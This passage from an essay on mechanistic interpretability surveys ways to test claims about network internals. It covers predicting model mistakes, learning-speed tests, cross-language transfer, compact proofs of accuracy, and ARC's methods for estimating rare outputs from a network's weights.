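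The probe was the best method on ordinary price questions but little better than guessing after the currency changed. It had probably learned something that correlates with right answers only on the original prompts. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered tasks but had no advantage on ordinary exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law. Huang and colleagues think this is because the only mechanism they knew for those questions was the multiple-choice format.

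Some variables in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy in swap tests but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The method also assumes that right answers come from the known mechanism, so it would wrongly predict a mistake if the model had another way to reach the right answer. Because the method first runs the model on the altered prompt, it can predict whether an answer is right, but not how the model will do on prompts that nobody has run.

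### Predicting what a network will learn quickly

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes that a network implements an algorithm in virtue of how quickly it learns other input-output mappings. Morrison's example is a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add two, which is 2x + 2, or add one and then double, which is 2(x + 1). It might also have memorised the four answers. These possibilities differ in how many adjustments it takes to reach a new mapping:

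| Current method | Adjustments to reach 4x + 2 | Adjustments to reach 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | One: change 2x to 4x | Two: change both numbers |
| 2(x + 1) | Two: change it to 4(x + ½) | One: change it to 4(x + 1) |
| Four memorised answers | Four | Four |

A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster, and one that adds first should learn 4x + 4 faster.

Morrison trained two small networks on the original mapping, with the same layers but different random starting weights, and then trained them further on new mappings. Network A was faster at learning 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12. Network B was faster at learning 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2. Morrison concludes that A doesn't implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that B doesn't implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2.

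Network B might have learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4 because the answers for 4x + 2 are closer to the old answers. Their mean squared difference from the old answers over the four inputs is 30, compared with 54 for 4x + 4. But this can't explain why network A learned 4x + 4 faster, since both networks started from almost the same answers.

Most accounts of implementation, including the step claim, depend on finding a part of the network that stands for 2x or x + 1. Morrison objects that researchers have found such parts for only a handful of circuits and tasks, and that networks may rarely have them. Inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1), even with new inputs. Learning speed can distinguish them without an alignment map, so it avoids the problem of maps flexible enough to fit any program.

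Morrison accepts that the proposal makes a network's algorithm depend on its training data and on the rule that adjusts its weights. If two people chose different training methods for identical copies of a network, they could have to say that the copies implement different algorithms, even though every swap gives the same result in both. The number of adjustments also depends on how we write the program. If a program stores the number c = 2 once and computes c·x + c, it multiplies first, yet a single change to c = 4 gives 4x + 4. Ordinary training also adjusts all the weights at once, so the number of adjustments is only a rough guide to speed. Learning speed therefore seems more useful as evidence for a step claim, which is how Evans used learning, than as a definition.

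### Training in one setting and testing in another

If a coding model represents what a program computes separately from the programming language, and reuses that representation across languages, teaching it a new function in one language should also teach it the function in others. To test this, Christensen and colleagues trained each model on nine Python examples of a single function with an invented name. This training changed the models' weights, whereas the team's experiments with transplanted activations did not. One of the functions, "vantril", counts the different digits in a number, so 5575 gives 2.

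The more capable models could then write each function in more than one of the nine other languages, but not in all nine. The control model, Pythia-6.9B, learned the Python version but didn't transfer it, even to other languages it knew. This supports the reuse claim for the capable models. However, vantril is an ordinary calculation under a new name, so a model may only have had to connect the name with something it could already do. But two of the four functions, including kanex, were more arbitrary sequences of steps.

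Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report a case where such a forecast failed. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law would explain that success:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them. If the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, a little more training should have been enough for it to predict forces.

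After further training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model still predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on the sizes of the forces in 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance, although doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

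Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for different samples. The five formulas are weak evidence for five distinct rules, since a formula search on poor predictions may mostly fit the errors. The test is also somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the training data contained little information about one of the masses. But the positions do give the distance, and the transformer didn't use that properly either, which counts against the claim that it had a reusable version of Newton's law. The transformer may still compute something like acceleration when it predicts positions, in a form that further training didn't use.

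The same approach was more informative about the board game Othello, because it suggested what the models had learned instead. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves, then trained them further on new tasks that depended on the board. The models tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When a model had to reconstruct the board, its version often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The model seems to have kept little more information about the board than it needed to play legally.

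### Proving accuracy without running every input

An explanation can also make it quicker to establish how accurate a network is. To test whether the copying network doubles every whole number from 0 to 100, we have to run it 101 times. But if we know that ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, we can calculate from the weights that the output is (1·1 + 1·1)·x = 2x for every non-negative x.

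Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to measure the quality of explanations. A good explanation should allow a proof that guarantees the model's high accuracy and is much shorter than checking every input. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

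Each transformer has one attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. On the input 39, 39, 40, 39, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3.4 : 1, so the 40 gets 3.4/6.4, or 53%, of the attention.

Because the head takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that a network that is right on certain simple inputs is also right on mixtures of them. A simple input contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer), and one other. For the input 12, 25, 40, 7, it is enough to check inputs such as 12, 12, 40, 7 and 25, 25, 40, 7. If we ignore the order of the first three numbers, there are 178,816 simple inputs, about one for every 94 possible inputs. The proof accounts for order by assuming the worst one. It also calculates the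 network's main matrices once and reuses them, so each case takes very little computation.

Another proof uses more of the explanation to avoid going through even these cases. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simple inputs | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
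| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because a proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually higher when the explanation described the network's attention more exactly, so the guarantee also partly measures how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging any causal explanation of a network and cites two later papers that use it.

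The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of 0.01. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest estimating the typical error instead of proving a worst-case bound.

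### Estimating averages from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, which funded that project, is now developing such estimates. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by running random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

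The organisation's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, from which an algorithm can estimate average outputs at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure. If 100 random inputs all give an output of 1, the sampling estimate of the average is 1. The algorithm may count those 100 outputs but may not assume that other inputs behave similarly unless the explanation gives a reason.

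The doubling networks are simple enough that we can compare the two approaches. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then half of them are negative and give 0. The average output is 2/√(2π), or about 0.798, which we can calculate from the weights without running the network. An estimate from 10,000 runs on random inputs would typically be off by about 0.012.

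In deeper networks, an exact calculation is usually impractical. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, approximate the result by following the distribution of the activations from layer to layer. They track the averages, how the activations vary together and, for more accuracy, how the distribution departs from a bell curve. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer. They also proved that, for a related class of networks and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width.

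These networks had random weights, and extending the results to trained networks remains an open problem. The Alignment Research Center eventually plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

The introduction to a talk called *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability. This definition would set a different standard from the step claim. A random network could have an explanation in this sense even though it hasn't learned a function, and the Alignment Research Center doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations.

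### Are these only more outputs?

Answers to altered prompts, answers after further training and average answers are all outputs. A sceptic could therefore say that a claim about a network's internals is just a claim about a longer table of inputs and outputs.

This is partly right, because we can treat a step claim as an output claim whose "inputs" include changes to the network. But the entries in a table, however long, give no reason to expect any other entry. From the carry claim, we can predict before any test that changing neuron 12 will change the answer to 57 + 68 from 125 to 115 and leave the answer to 21 + 34 at 55, and the reason is the same for all 4,500 changes. If the answers to 300 of those sums didn't change, we would need to revise the claim, whereas someone compiling a table would just record the 300 results.

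The Alignment Research Center had the same problem when it formulated its principle. In the first version, an explanation could satisfy the principle by containing only the network's average output. The revised version adds a second input, the context, and requires good estimates on average over randomly chosen contexts. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for a huge number of contexts, so it has to contain information that the algorithm can use to work them out.

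A researcher can also turn a good claim into a lookup table by adding an exception for every failure. Suppose a network matches a program except on one pair of inputs. Adding an exception for that pair would make the program fit the network exactly. But Geiger and colleagues, who tie explanation to generalisation, suggest that the simpler program may be more useful for prediction. A researcher who adds an exception should test it on inputs other than those that prompted it.

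### How much of the network a claim has to explain

Some of these forecasts need a much fuller explanation of the network than others. Huang and colleagues could predict mistakes after locating a single variable. A compact proof about a large language model would need a much more complete explanation, because every unexplained part lowers the guarantee. The Alignment Research Center's approach might avoid this difficulty, since its explanations don't have to make sense to people, but it hasn't yet been shown to work on large trained models. For now, anyone who says they know how a large model does arithmetic should name the variables they have located, the range of sums they tested, and how much of the model's performance remains unexplained.
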